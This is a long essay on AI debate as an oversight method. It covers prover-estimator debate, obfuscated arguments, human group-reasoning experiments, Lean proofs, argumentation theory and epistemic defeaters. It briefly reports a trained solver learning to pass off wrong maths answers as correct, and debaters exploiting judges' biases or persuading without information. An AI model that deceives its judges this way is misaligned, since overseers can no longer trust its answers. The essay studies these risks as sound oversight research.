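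Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to dispute one subclaim, and nine times out of ten he would choose wrongly. Now he can reject her conclusion without locating the error, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true.

Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low and has the human check it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. The hidden flaw no longer helps her, because she cannot find it either.

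Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average score when her answers are wrong. The reply needs only moderately more computation than her strategy. An honest Alice can still win, but only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and can find a *stable* argument. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

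An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. In the corrected definition, if each part has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a *ρ* of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10, because if exactly one step is false, a 10% doubt about each step is enough to make the proof certainly wrong.

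Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of three levels, a fully fragile argument has 1,000 branches, and training would need something like 1,000 debates before it began to reward honesty. If *ρ* is 4, the number of debates falls to about 4³, or 64.

### What the new rules assume

These rules protect the judge, but they also reject some sound arguments. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, Bob can defeat her just as he defeats a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe mistake, since the rules provide no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

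Barnes doubts that prover-estimator debate solves the original problem. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an essay introducing the idea, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the rules do not solve the examples in *Debate update*. In those examples, it was difficult to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones when both were long and fragile. A judge could always avoid being misled by distrusting every such argument, including the honest ones. Barnes would like rules that depend on whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician who can quickly tell whether a proposed step is sound might then win with a long proof.

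How much the rules help therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Medical questions with many separate studies may often meet this condition. Independence is harder to be sure of in a trial where three witnesses may have talked to each other, and the human judge would have to notice if they had. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical steps separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

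The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It is not known whether ordinary training would find a similar strategy. The limit on the size of Bob's strategy grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, and for ten subclaims this factor alone is about a billion.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving said in the comments that if Alice were a much stronger model, she could probably make arguments Bob could not defend against. Using two copies of one model, as Carro and colleagues did, would help. It would not correct consistent mistakes by the human judge, such as rating every pleasant-sounding claim as likely. Alice could then steer the debate toward such a claim, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting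 his own earlier estimates. Irving called this a big issue.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about how often obfuscation would occur in practice. Three 100-word turns about Concorde leave almost no room to hide a flaw, whereas the people who encountered the problem in Barnes and Christiano's debates had worked through long physics arguments. Irving thinks most later experiments have been too weak to detect it. Barnes would prefer fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges, and would ask whether they reach the right answer nearly every time instead of whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

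## Questions on which a correct argument wins and stays won

Small groups of untrained people already meet Barnes's standard, the right answer nearly every time, on certain puzzles. In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis described what such puzzles have in common. An answer is *demonstrable* if four conditions hold:

1. The group shares a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer within that system.
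3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. A member who has the solution also has the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

The last two conditions concern people, so an answer can be demonstrable to one judge and not to another. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers may convince a student and mean nothing to a small child.

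By contrast, when jurors disagree on a matter of judgement, such as how much to award for a broken leg, nobody can show that £20,000 is correct. On such questions, groups tend to settle on whatever most members, or the most confident ones, already think.

According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of university lecture notes, one member with the right answer can win over the group when the solution comes as a sudden insight, but otherwise the group usually accepts the right answer only if at least two members reach it. If each member of a group of four has a 20% chance of finding the answer alone, at least one member will find it in 59% of groups, at least two in 18%, and a majority in only 3%.

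### Four cards

The best-known puzzle of this kind is the *Wason selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

The tempting answer is E and 4, but the right one is E and 7.

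| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| E | Yes, if it is an odd number |
| K | No, because the rule concerns only vowels |
| 4 | No, because any letter may go with an even number |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel |

It takes only a sentence or two to talk someone out of the answer "E and 4". If the 7 has an A on its back, it breaks the rule, and a person who didn't turn it over would never know. Talking someone out of "E and 7" is much harder. A critic could say that the rule mentions vowels and even numbers, so those are the cards to test, but that is probably the thought that misled people in the first place, and an A behind the 7 would still break the rule.

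*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) describes a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 70% to 80% of people solved a reasoning task in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% working alone.

These figures don't measure how often people abandoned the right answer. Suppose 15% of people are right before a discussion and 75% afterwards. The discussion corrected 71% of the wrong answers if nobody who was right changed sides, and 88% if everybody who was right did. In the second case, the reversal ratio was below 1.

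Larger samples show less dramatic gains. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos collected 500 online discussions of the task for *DeliData* (2021), and 64% of the groups did better after talking than their members had done alone. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), which uses the same discussions, reports that in 44% of the groups where somebody ended with the solution, no member had started with it.

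### How often people gave up the right answer

Trouche and colleagues measured reversals from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. They collected reasons that earlier participants had given for right and wrong answers, and showed new participants a reason that opposed their answer. In one puzzle, participants had to work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

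In another puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell.

| Puzzle and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
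| Bat and ball, and two similar puzzles, one written argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle, one written argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, written arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Marriage puzzle, one argument picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Marriage puzzle, group discussion | 36 of 68 | 0 of 19 |

In the four experiments with written arguments, people gave up 43% of their wrong answers and none of their 79 right ones. Allowing for chance, the true rate for right answers is probably below 4%, so the reversal ratio (the rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones) is probably above 10. The ratio for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts was 1.9.

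Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the winning argument had persuaded people only because it sounded good. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which really is impossible to tell, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer, though the same arguments had earlier corrected around 40% of wrong answers.

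In the group discussions, all 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it. In five of them, a single person persuaded the other members, who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, someone with a wrong answer was more confident than anyone with the right one.

The researchers left out a twelfth group, which dropped a member's right answer after deciding that "married" and "not married" might leave out some people, such as widowers. Nobody in that group had misunderstood the logic, but they had raised a question about the two terms that logic could not settle.

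In the table, an answer to the marriage puzzle also counts as right only if the person could justify it. People probably give up right answers much more easily when they reached them by luck. In a later experiment with the same puzzle, students had to give a first answer after 20 seconds, and 27% of these answers were right, slightly fewer than random guessing would achieve. That share fell over the next few minutes, before the students had talked to each other.

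### Passing the argument on

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) ran that later experiment, reported in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, to test whether people who accept a correct argument can then convince others. They put 226 students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Half the groups could discuss the puzzles with their neighbours, and the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers. Discussion spread the right answer through whole groups, even when only 2 students out of 14 or 3 out of 24 had it at first. Looking at answers improved results no faster than working alone. One discussion group started with no right answers and never found one.

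The researchers then built chains of eight generations online. Each person who had abandoned the wrong answer wrote an argument in their own words, and the researchers showed some of these arguments to the next generation. The eighth generation's arguments worked about as well as the first's. The researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments, so the chains don't show that every convert could have kept the process going.

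An incomplete argument convinced only 22% of readers who had started with the common wrong answer, compared with 50% for a complete one. But 18 of the 26 readers it convinced then wrote out the full reasoning themselves, so they had evidently worked out the missing steps.

Other kinds of influence were much less effective. When people heard that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer, none switched to it. When the experimenters told people the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, but only about a third of those who accepted it could explain it.

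Claidière and colleagues don't report how many students gave up a right answer. They assume in their computer model of how beliefs spread that nobody does, based partly on Trouche and colleagues' results. Since the right answer spread through whole groups, few students can have lost it for good, but some may have wavered.

### Right answers that are hard to defend

A correct argument does not always win, even in simple arithmetic. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector spent €140 and received €160. The tempting wrong answer is €10, which assumes that buying the stamp back at a higher price cancels the first gain. When Trouche and colleagues gave this problem to groups of ten-year-olds, only 8 of the 13 groups where somebody had the right answer settled on it, compared with 14 of 15 for two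 other arithmetic problems.

They suggest that the children could do the correct sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other one. The wording of the problem matters too. In an earlier study, 46% of undergraduates gave the wrong answer when the collector traded the same object twice, but only 12% did when the collector traded two different objects. An arguer who chooses how to describe the problem could use this to help either side.

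Discussion can also make judgments worse when the judges lack a concept they need. In 1993 Levin and Druyan found that children did worse after discussing a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Trouche and colleagues think the children who were wrong may have had the more sensible arguments, given what the group knew.

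Nobody in the puzzle experiments was trying to deceive anyone, and the people who made wrong arguments believed them. Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007) came closer to a conflict of interest. Its participants worked on the Wason task through competitive auctions and learned as much as cooperative groups did. But they learned partly from their payoffs, which depended on somebody already knowing the answer, and competing in an auction is different from arguing for a falsehood.

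Human advisers may also be too timid to show how persuasive a false argument can be. In *Demonstrability, Difficulty and Persuasion*, Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues paid advisers to sell their solutions to clients, so advisers did best by pushing every solution, however doubtful. Advisers who lacked confidence held back, which made them less persuasive on difficult problems.

An AI system trained to win may not hold back from arguing for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to pass off wrong answers to mathematics problems as correct. A competent person can be shown the right answers to such problems, but the solver's judge failed the third condition because it could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

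### Proofs too long to follow

A judge who follows a short demonstration has in effect checked the answer. Such checking becomes unreliable on longer proofs, even if the judge is good at judging each step. Suppose a critic questions every step of a proof, and the judge mistakenly rejects a sound step 1% of the time and catches a false one 90% of the time. The table compares sound proofs with proofs that contain one false step.

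| Steps in the proof | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 96% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 95% | 99.5% | 1.05 |

A judge who can't follow a proof can defer to someone who can, but this works less well than understanding it. Mercier and colleagues tested deference with a perceptual task in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019). Most people adopted an expert's answer after seeing for themselves that the expert was reliable. Only a minority of them mentioned the expertise when they tried to convince others, and people who only read about the expertise deferred less than those who had seen it.

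Mathematicians can avoid the errors in the table by having a computer check the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a *formal proof* is one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program checks every step. Theorems with formal proofs include Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem. A critic's rhetoric can't make the program reject a valid step, and the program is as accurate after 300 steps as it was at the start.

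In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. The post also recommends testing AI-written Lean code in several ways before relying on it.

An arguer can still mislead people about what the computer checked. When the proof checker Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An arguer who entered a company's assets and debts as natural numbers could therefore prove that its assets minus its debts is never negative. The proof would be valid, but an investor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the company was solvent.

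The written proof and the formal one can also differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. The computer's verdict on the formal theorem would still stand, but it would not show that a different written argument is correct. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) worries that such mismatches will go unnoticed when AI systems write more code than anyone can review.

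People therefore still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. This is often much less work than checking the proof, and a critic can sometimes settle it with one example, such as a company with assets of 3 and debts of 5, which satisfies the arguer's statement but is insolvent. Other disagreements about meaning can't be settled this way. A computer can check what follows if everyone is either married or not, but it can't decide whether a widower counts as unmarried.

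### Why moral and political questions are harder

The reversal ratio should be high when the judge could not have found the answer alone but can follow a short argument for it. Many questions in arithmetic and logic are like this, as are some factual ones, such as whether a quotation appears in a document the judge can open. The ratio should be lower when the judge has to take facts on trust. The lone AI judges who gave up right answers when their panels disagreed were in that position, because they could not demonstrate the facts to the others.

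Moral and political disputes often fail the first condition, because the two sides don't share a system for ranking what matters. Logic can still expose a contradiction. Someone might believe that it is wrong to eat animals that can suffer but fine to eat pork. If a critic shows that pigs can suffer, the person has to give up one of the two beliefs, but the demonstration doesn't establish which. Different arguers could use it to talk the same person out of either one.

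Political questions usually mix fact and value. Whether a higher minimum wage cost jobs in a particular city is a question of fact, though a difficult one. People who agree on the answer may still disagree about whether better pay for most workers would justify some losing their jobs, because they weigh the two differently. Someone might win the factual dispute honestly and then claim to have settled the value question too.

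As in the studies of political persuasion, researchers can't tell whether a reversal on a question of value moved people toward or away from a correct answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared discussions of the Wason task with a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. It scored the Wason discussions against the correct cards, but had no answer key for the classroom discussion.

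## Tests that ask whether a reversal lasts

Even on the card puzzle, a critic might briefly talk someone out of the right answer before a friend talks them back into it. The reversal test flags the argument for the right answer because of the first change of mind and does not count the second.

Several amended tests wait to see whether a reversal lasts. They look for a *stable verdict*, which survives further replies from both sides or returns after a critic has reversed it. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stable arguments are something else, namely arguments whose conclusions tolerate small doubts about their parts.)

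### Letting someone answer the critic

The simplest amendment to the reversal test lets the critic's opponent reply. The two sides alternate for *n* replies, starting with the critic. Each side chooses a reply that leads to the verdict it wants, given how the other side will respond. The amended test flags an argument if this *best play* ends in a different verdict from the one the argument first produced. With *n* = 1, this is the original test. With *n* = 2, it flags an argument only if the critic has a reply whose reversal of the verdict the other side cannot undo.

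If the judge can follow the replies, this test clears both true claims from the earlier table. Mercury's closeness to the Sun is no longer persuasive once someone adds that Mercury has almost no atmosphere to hold heat, and neither is Sydney's size once someone explains that a capital is a seat of government. No reply can refute 7 × 13 = 91, so the test still flags the argument that 91 is prime.

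The amendment also sorts the coin boxes correctly if the arguers have to open all five. The first and third openings led the judge to say "odd", which is also the final verdict. The second and fourth led the judge to say "even", so the amended test flags only those two, while the original test flagged all four.

The test doesn't help if the judge always believes the last speaker, because the result then depends only on whether *n* is odd or even. The test flags every argument if the critic speaks last and none if the other side does.

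In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey study a simplified debate in which two sides take turns revealing facts and both argue as well as possible. They prove that the right answer wins if each side has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, because either side can then do so alone. With even one turn fewer, the judge can end up as far from the truth as possible.

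Suppose the last speaker has an advantage, so that when both sides argue as well as they can, the judge ends up 35% confident of guilt if the defence speaks last and 75% confident if the prosecutor does. Whatever the correct figure is, at least one of these is off by 20 points or more. A large gap between the two orders is therefore a sign that the debate is not leading the judge to the correct figure.

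### Arguments that attack each other

It can be hard to say in advance how many turns a dispute needs. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, avoids the question by treating a dispute as a network of arguments. The network records only which arguments attack which, and leaves out who makes each argument and when.

A cautious reasoner works through the network in steps:

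1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Accept every argument whose attackers all face an attack from something already accepted.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

Dung calls the result the *grounded extension*. In the burglary trial, let A be the prosecutor's argument from the van, B the defence's reply that the defendant was delivering a parcel, and C the delivery firm's log, which lists no such parcel. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the reasoner accepts it, and then accepts A because C defeats B, A's only attacker. C has *reinstated* A. The original reversal test would have flagged A because of B.

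Now suppose the defendant testifies to having delivered a parcel there that day. The testimony can be true only if the log is incomplete, so B and C attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious reasoner cannot accept any of them.

A less cautious reasoner could choose either verdict. Dung allows any set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside the set. Two such sets here cannot be enlarged without breaking these conditions. One contains only B and supports acquittal, and the other contains A and C and supports conviction.

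If a judge's verdicts can always be reversed because every argument has a reply and every reply has another, a cautious reasoner accepts nothing, while a bold one can accept either everything the prosecution says or everything the defence says. Accepting nothing is better than calling every argument misleading, because the exchange has settled nothing. But the court still needs a verdict, so it has to use some other rule, such as the burden of proof.

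Dung proves that this ambiguity disappears if no chain of attacks loops or goes on forever. There is then exactly one set of arguments to accept, no matter how bold the reasoner is. A dispute would meet this condition if every line of objection soon ended in a calculation that anyone can check.

However, the theory takes the list of attacks as given. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins because nobody has attacked the last remark, whether or not it is true. Somebody has to decide which attacks succeed, and if critics can persuade that judge of anything,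 they can add an attack wherever they like.

### Tom Grabit's mother

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to define knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true merely by luck. Suppose Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at the one real barn. He is right that it is a barn, but most people hesitate to say that he knows it. One solution is to require that knowledge have no *defeaters*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a defeater in this sense is a true statement that would make a person's belief no longer justified if they learned it. In Henry's case, one such statement is that the town is full of fake barns.

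In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson pointed out that some defeaters are misleading. In their example, a witness sees Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat and leave. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin, John, was at the library. She really does say this, and if the witness heard it, the witness would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. But Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar and John does not exist, so the witness seems to have known all along that Tom took the book.

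Mrs Grabit is a critic who can reverse a correct verdict by falsely suggesting that Tom has a twin. Some philosophers dismiss what she says because the suggestion is false, but a judge who cannot tell which suggestions are false cannot apply this test. Others dismiss it because her habit of lying defeats it in turn. They count something as a genuine defeater only if no further fact defeats it.

The philosopher John Pollock made the second idea precise by assessing arguments in rounds. Every argument stands in round 0. In each later round, an argument falls if an argument that stood in the previous round attacks it, and otherwise it stands. An argument is *ultimately undefeated* if it stands in every round from some point on. In the table, A is the witness's evidence, B is Mrs Grabit's statement and C is the evidence that she lies.

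| Round | Standing if C attacks B and B attacks A | Standing if B also attacks C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 1 | C | None |
| 2 | A, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, C | None |
| 4 | A, C | A, B, C |

In the middle column, the witness's evidence is defeated once and then permanently reinstated. In the last column, Mrs Grabit has also cast doubt on the person who calls her a liar. All three arguments now alternate endlessly between defeated and reinstated, so none is ultimately undefeated.

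Lehrer and Paxson's own solution does not depend on further replies. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge: Undefeated JTB"* that they count a fact as a defeater only if the believer was justified in thinking it false. The witness had no views about Mrs Grabit, so Mrs Grabit's statement does not count. But if a teacher believes that someone in the class owns a Ford only because Mr Nogot seems to own one, the fact that Nogot has no Ford does count, even if another student owns one. In Lehrer's later version, a counterargument refutes a justification only if it appeals to an error in what the believer accepts, according to UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*.

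Under a rule like this, a critic could overturn an argument only by denying something it relied on. For example, the argument that 91 is prime assumed that 91 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, so a critic could cite the fact that 7 × 13 = 91. But a critic could not use Mercury's position against the argument about Venus's atmosphere, because that argument doesn't rely on it.

People can disagree about what an argument relies on, though. Hauptli quotes an example in which a mad bishop falsely denounces the priest at a wedding as a fraud. The guests correctly believe that the couple is married. They probably had good reason to assume that the bishop had made no such accusation, so Lehrer and Paxson's rule might let the accusation count against their belief.

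### Objections to counting every fact

Being ultimately undefeated may not be enough for knowledge. Gilbert Harman imagined a woman named Jill who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She has missed the television broadcasts in which the leader's supporters falsely claim that the bullet killed someone else. Further facts defeat the evidence from the broadcasts, but Harman thought Jill still did not know about the assassination. This matters less for a test of arguments, because the newspaper report did not mislead Jill, even if she was lucky to read it instead of watching television.

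Another objection is that the requirement is too strict. Williams argues in *Still a new problem for defeasibility* that it prevents people from knowing *that they know* anything they learned from experience. A judge has a similar difficulty in practice, since being sure an argument is ultimately undefeated would mean ruling out replies nobody has thought of yet.

The definition also refers to all the facts, which no judge has. *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes what a person is justified in believing now from what they would be justified in believing after all possible relevant reasoning, which it calls "justification in the limit". A debate that stops after an hour gives the judge only the first kind of justification.

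### Support that survives all further scrutiny

The philosopher Crispin Wright used lasting support to propose an account of truth itself. As Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, summarises it, a statement is *superassertible* if some available body of information warrants it and every achievable enlargement of that information still does. If verdicts take the place of warrant, the verdict *v* qualifies when there is some history *h* for which

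*V*(*h*, *k*) = *v* for every continuation *k*.

A verdict can qualify even if it was reversed earlier. The verdict against Tom Grabit would qualify if, once the judge had learned enough about his mother, nothing anyone could add would overturn it.

If a judge's verdict depends only on what the judge has heard, and not on the order, then one body of information cannot settle the case permanently for guilt while another can settle it permanently for innocence. A judge who heard both would have to reach both verdicts at once. But a judge who commits to whatever comes first could end up permanently on either side.

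Edwards objects that many tests can give the wrong result even in ideal conditions. When each piece of evidence points the right way two-thirds of the time, as in the earlier example, a judge who has reached odds of 32 to 1 for the right verdict still has a 1 in 32 chance of returning to even odds at some point. No amount of such evidence can rule out a reversal, because an unlucky run could always follow. But if the verdict is wrong, further evidence is certain to bring the judge back to even odds eventually, so a verdict that has lasted a long time is probably right.

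In *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, Hoffmann argues that a true statement can lack lasting support and a false one can have it. Since nothing escapes from a black hole, a statement about exactly how much matter one contains could be true without any obtainable evidence for it. Hoffmann also thinks we can conceive of a false statement that no possible evidence would undermine, and that this gives us some reason to believe such statements are possible.

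The philosopher Timothy Kenyon replies that these cases convince us only because we start with a different idea of truth. Hoffmann answers that a defender of almost any theory could say the same, including someone who thought truth was whatever an oracle announced.

A test of arguments can avoid this dispute by treating lasting support as evidence of truth rather than as its definition. But it must still account for the difference between support and persuasion. Wright's account concerns what the information warrants, and a moving speech with no new information might change a judge's mind without adding to that.

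### Critics who may state only facts

Allowing critics only true statements that the judge can check can limit persuasion without information. Kovařík and Carey use nearly this rule. Their judge can check only one fact per debate, but they assume that debaters have no incentive to lie if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and punish it. The rule excludes invented evidence and the promises and threats that Kovařík and Carey fear a debater might use to manipulate a judge.

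A critic could still truthfully report that Tom's mother, Mrs Grabit, says he was abroad, and the judge could telephone her to confirm that she says so. In Costello and colleagues' third study, accurate claims also raised belief in conspiracy theories, though less than unrestricted claims did.

Selected facts can mislead even when both sides present them. Kovařík and Carey analyse disputes in which each fact is independent evidence and so multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. The order of the facts then makes no difference, and each side does best by presenting its strongest ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, three facts each multiply the odds of guilt by 8, and twenty facts each halve them. All 23 together make innocence 2,048 times as likely as guilt, but the judge may hear far fewer and so favour guilt.

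| Facts allowed per side | Odds of guilt after best play | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 to 1 | Guilty |
| 6 | 8 to 1 | Guilty |
| 9 | Even | Undecided |
| 12 | 1 to 8 | Innocent |
| 20 | 1 to 2,048 | Innocent |

When each side presents three facts, the judge hears only true, checkable statements but still reaches the wrong verdict, and swapping the speakers would not reveal the error. The judge can still detect it if both sides have to present their strongest facts first, because none of the defence's remaining facts can then be stronger than the last one it presented. A judge who knows there are 23 facts in all can work out that the 17 unheard ones might divide the odds of guilt by as much as 131,072, and should ask to hear more.

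Kovařík and Carey suggest other checks for selective arguers. The two sides could hold a second debate about whether one of them is arguing fairly, but this may be even harder to judge than the original question. Researchers could also give the judge an exam to see whether the arguments improved the judge's understanding.

### Changing who speaks last and who judges

Randomising the speaking order is fair to the arguers, but a judge who sides with the last speaker is then right only half the time. Running each case in both orders is more useful. Suppose two-thirds of AI judges respond to the arguments and are right 80% of the time, while the others side with the last speaker. With a random order, 70% of verdicts are right. If researchers run each case in both orders and discard verdicts that change, 80% of the remaining verdicts are right, but a third of the cases have no verdict.

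Asking for a single verdict at the end is easier, but even then, jurors in Engel and colleagues' study favoured the side they heard last.

Several independent judges can cancel out one another's mistakes, which may be why majority votes did well after Carro and colleagues' debates. But they cannot cancel out a mistake that most of them share. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions, but a common bias makes each right only 30% of the time on the rest. A majority vote would then usually be wrong on the questions affected by the bias.

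| Judges voting | Right on ordinary questions | Right on biased questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 80% |

The largest panel is the most accurate overall, but it gets almost every biased question wrong. Its wrong verdicts are also harder to reverse, because winning over a few judges no longer changes the result.

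Researchers can check for biases by measuring the reversal ratio on questions with known answers, though they need a lot of questions. Suppose a critic reverses 30 of 50 wrong verdicts and 10 of 50 right ones, a ratio of 3. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 5.5. If 80% of first verdicts are right, a judge should follow the critic only when the ratio is above 4, so this sample is too small to show whether the judge should do so. With ten times as many verdicts in the same proportions, the range narrows to about 2.5 to 3.6, which is entirely below 4, so the judge should keep the first verdict.

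### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Measuring a bias is harder when nobody knows which questions it affects. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes a debate rule for this situation. As in the long debates described earlier, the debaters break an argument down until they reach questions a person can answer. The rule assumes the person answers at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly.

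Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the person on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction *ε* of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case rests on one human judgement, Bob can overrule it and win. If it rests on a majority of 30 separate judgements, all in her favour, Bob can overrule only ten, and she still wins by 20 to 10.

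Under the original reversal test, a bias that every judge shares could protect a false verdict from any critic. Under this rule, Bob can defeat a claim that depends on the bias without convincing anyone that the bias exists, but he can also defeat true claims that rest on only a few judgements.

Bob has to choose in advance what to overrule, because otherwise he could overrule whatever hurt him most as the debate went on. A list of everything he would overrule would be too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The debaters ask Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time, and test him on sample questions to check that he does not overrule too many. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal beforehand, and UK AISI has no full solution to that.

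The error rate also depends on what "all questions" means. A person might be wrong on only 0.1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer every debate toward those questions, making the error rate in debates 100%. Researchers can see which questions debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

Comments under the proposal raise two more difficulties. The judgements that bear on any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, in which case Bob could overrule every one of them. It is also unclear how to measure *ε* without known answers. One suggested method is to give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time and compare the results. Another is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the most protection the system can have while still making useful progress,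 which may be less than it needs.

### False verdicts that last

A wrong verdict can be stable too, so stability is evidence that a verdict is right only if right verdicts last more often than wrong ones. If 90% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones survive further argument, survival triples the odds that a verdict is right, and a judge who was 80% confident should become 92% confident. If a bias shared by all the judges lets 90% of wrong verdicts survive as well, the judge should stay at 80%. Judges with different backgrounds would help, provided they do not all make the same mistake.

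A false verdict can also survive because the judge runs out of patience, even when nobody lies. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that raise a real but unlikely problem, which some equally unlikely fact resolves. Suppose each objection takes one turn to make and three turns to answer, and each side has ten turns. The honest side can fully answer only three, so an opponent who has four can leave one unanswered when the judge's patience runs out, and the judge decides against the truth.

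A judge can guard against this by noting whether the losing side ran out of replies or out of time, and allowing extra turns in the second case. But an arguer who never runs out of objections could then prolong the debate forever. Demski's scoring rule, which penalises an arguer when the next reply seems to defeat theirs, would discourage such objections if the judge waited for the full answer before scoring them.

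More time or more judges will not help when nobody can find the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument. Someone sympathetic to Wright might question whether a verdict can be false if no possible scrutiny would ever count against it. That doubt is fairly plausible for a verdict that a joke is funny, but much less so for engineers' verdict that a bridge is safe when they have overlooked an error in a long calculation. Their verdict might survive every debate, but superassertibility covers everything people could find out, including by driving a heavy lorry across the bridge. A judge who has to decide before the bridge is built can consider only what the arguers say.
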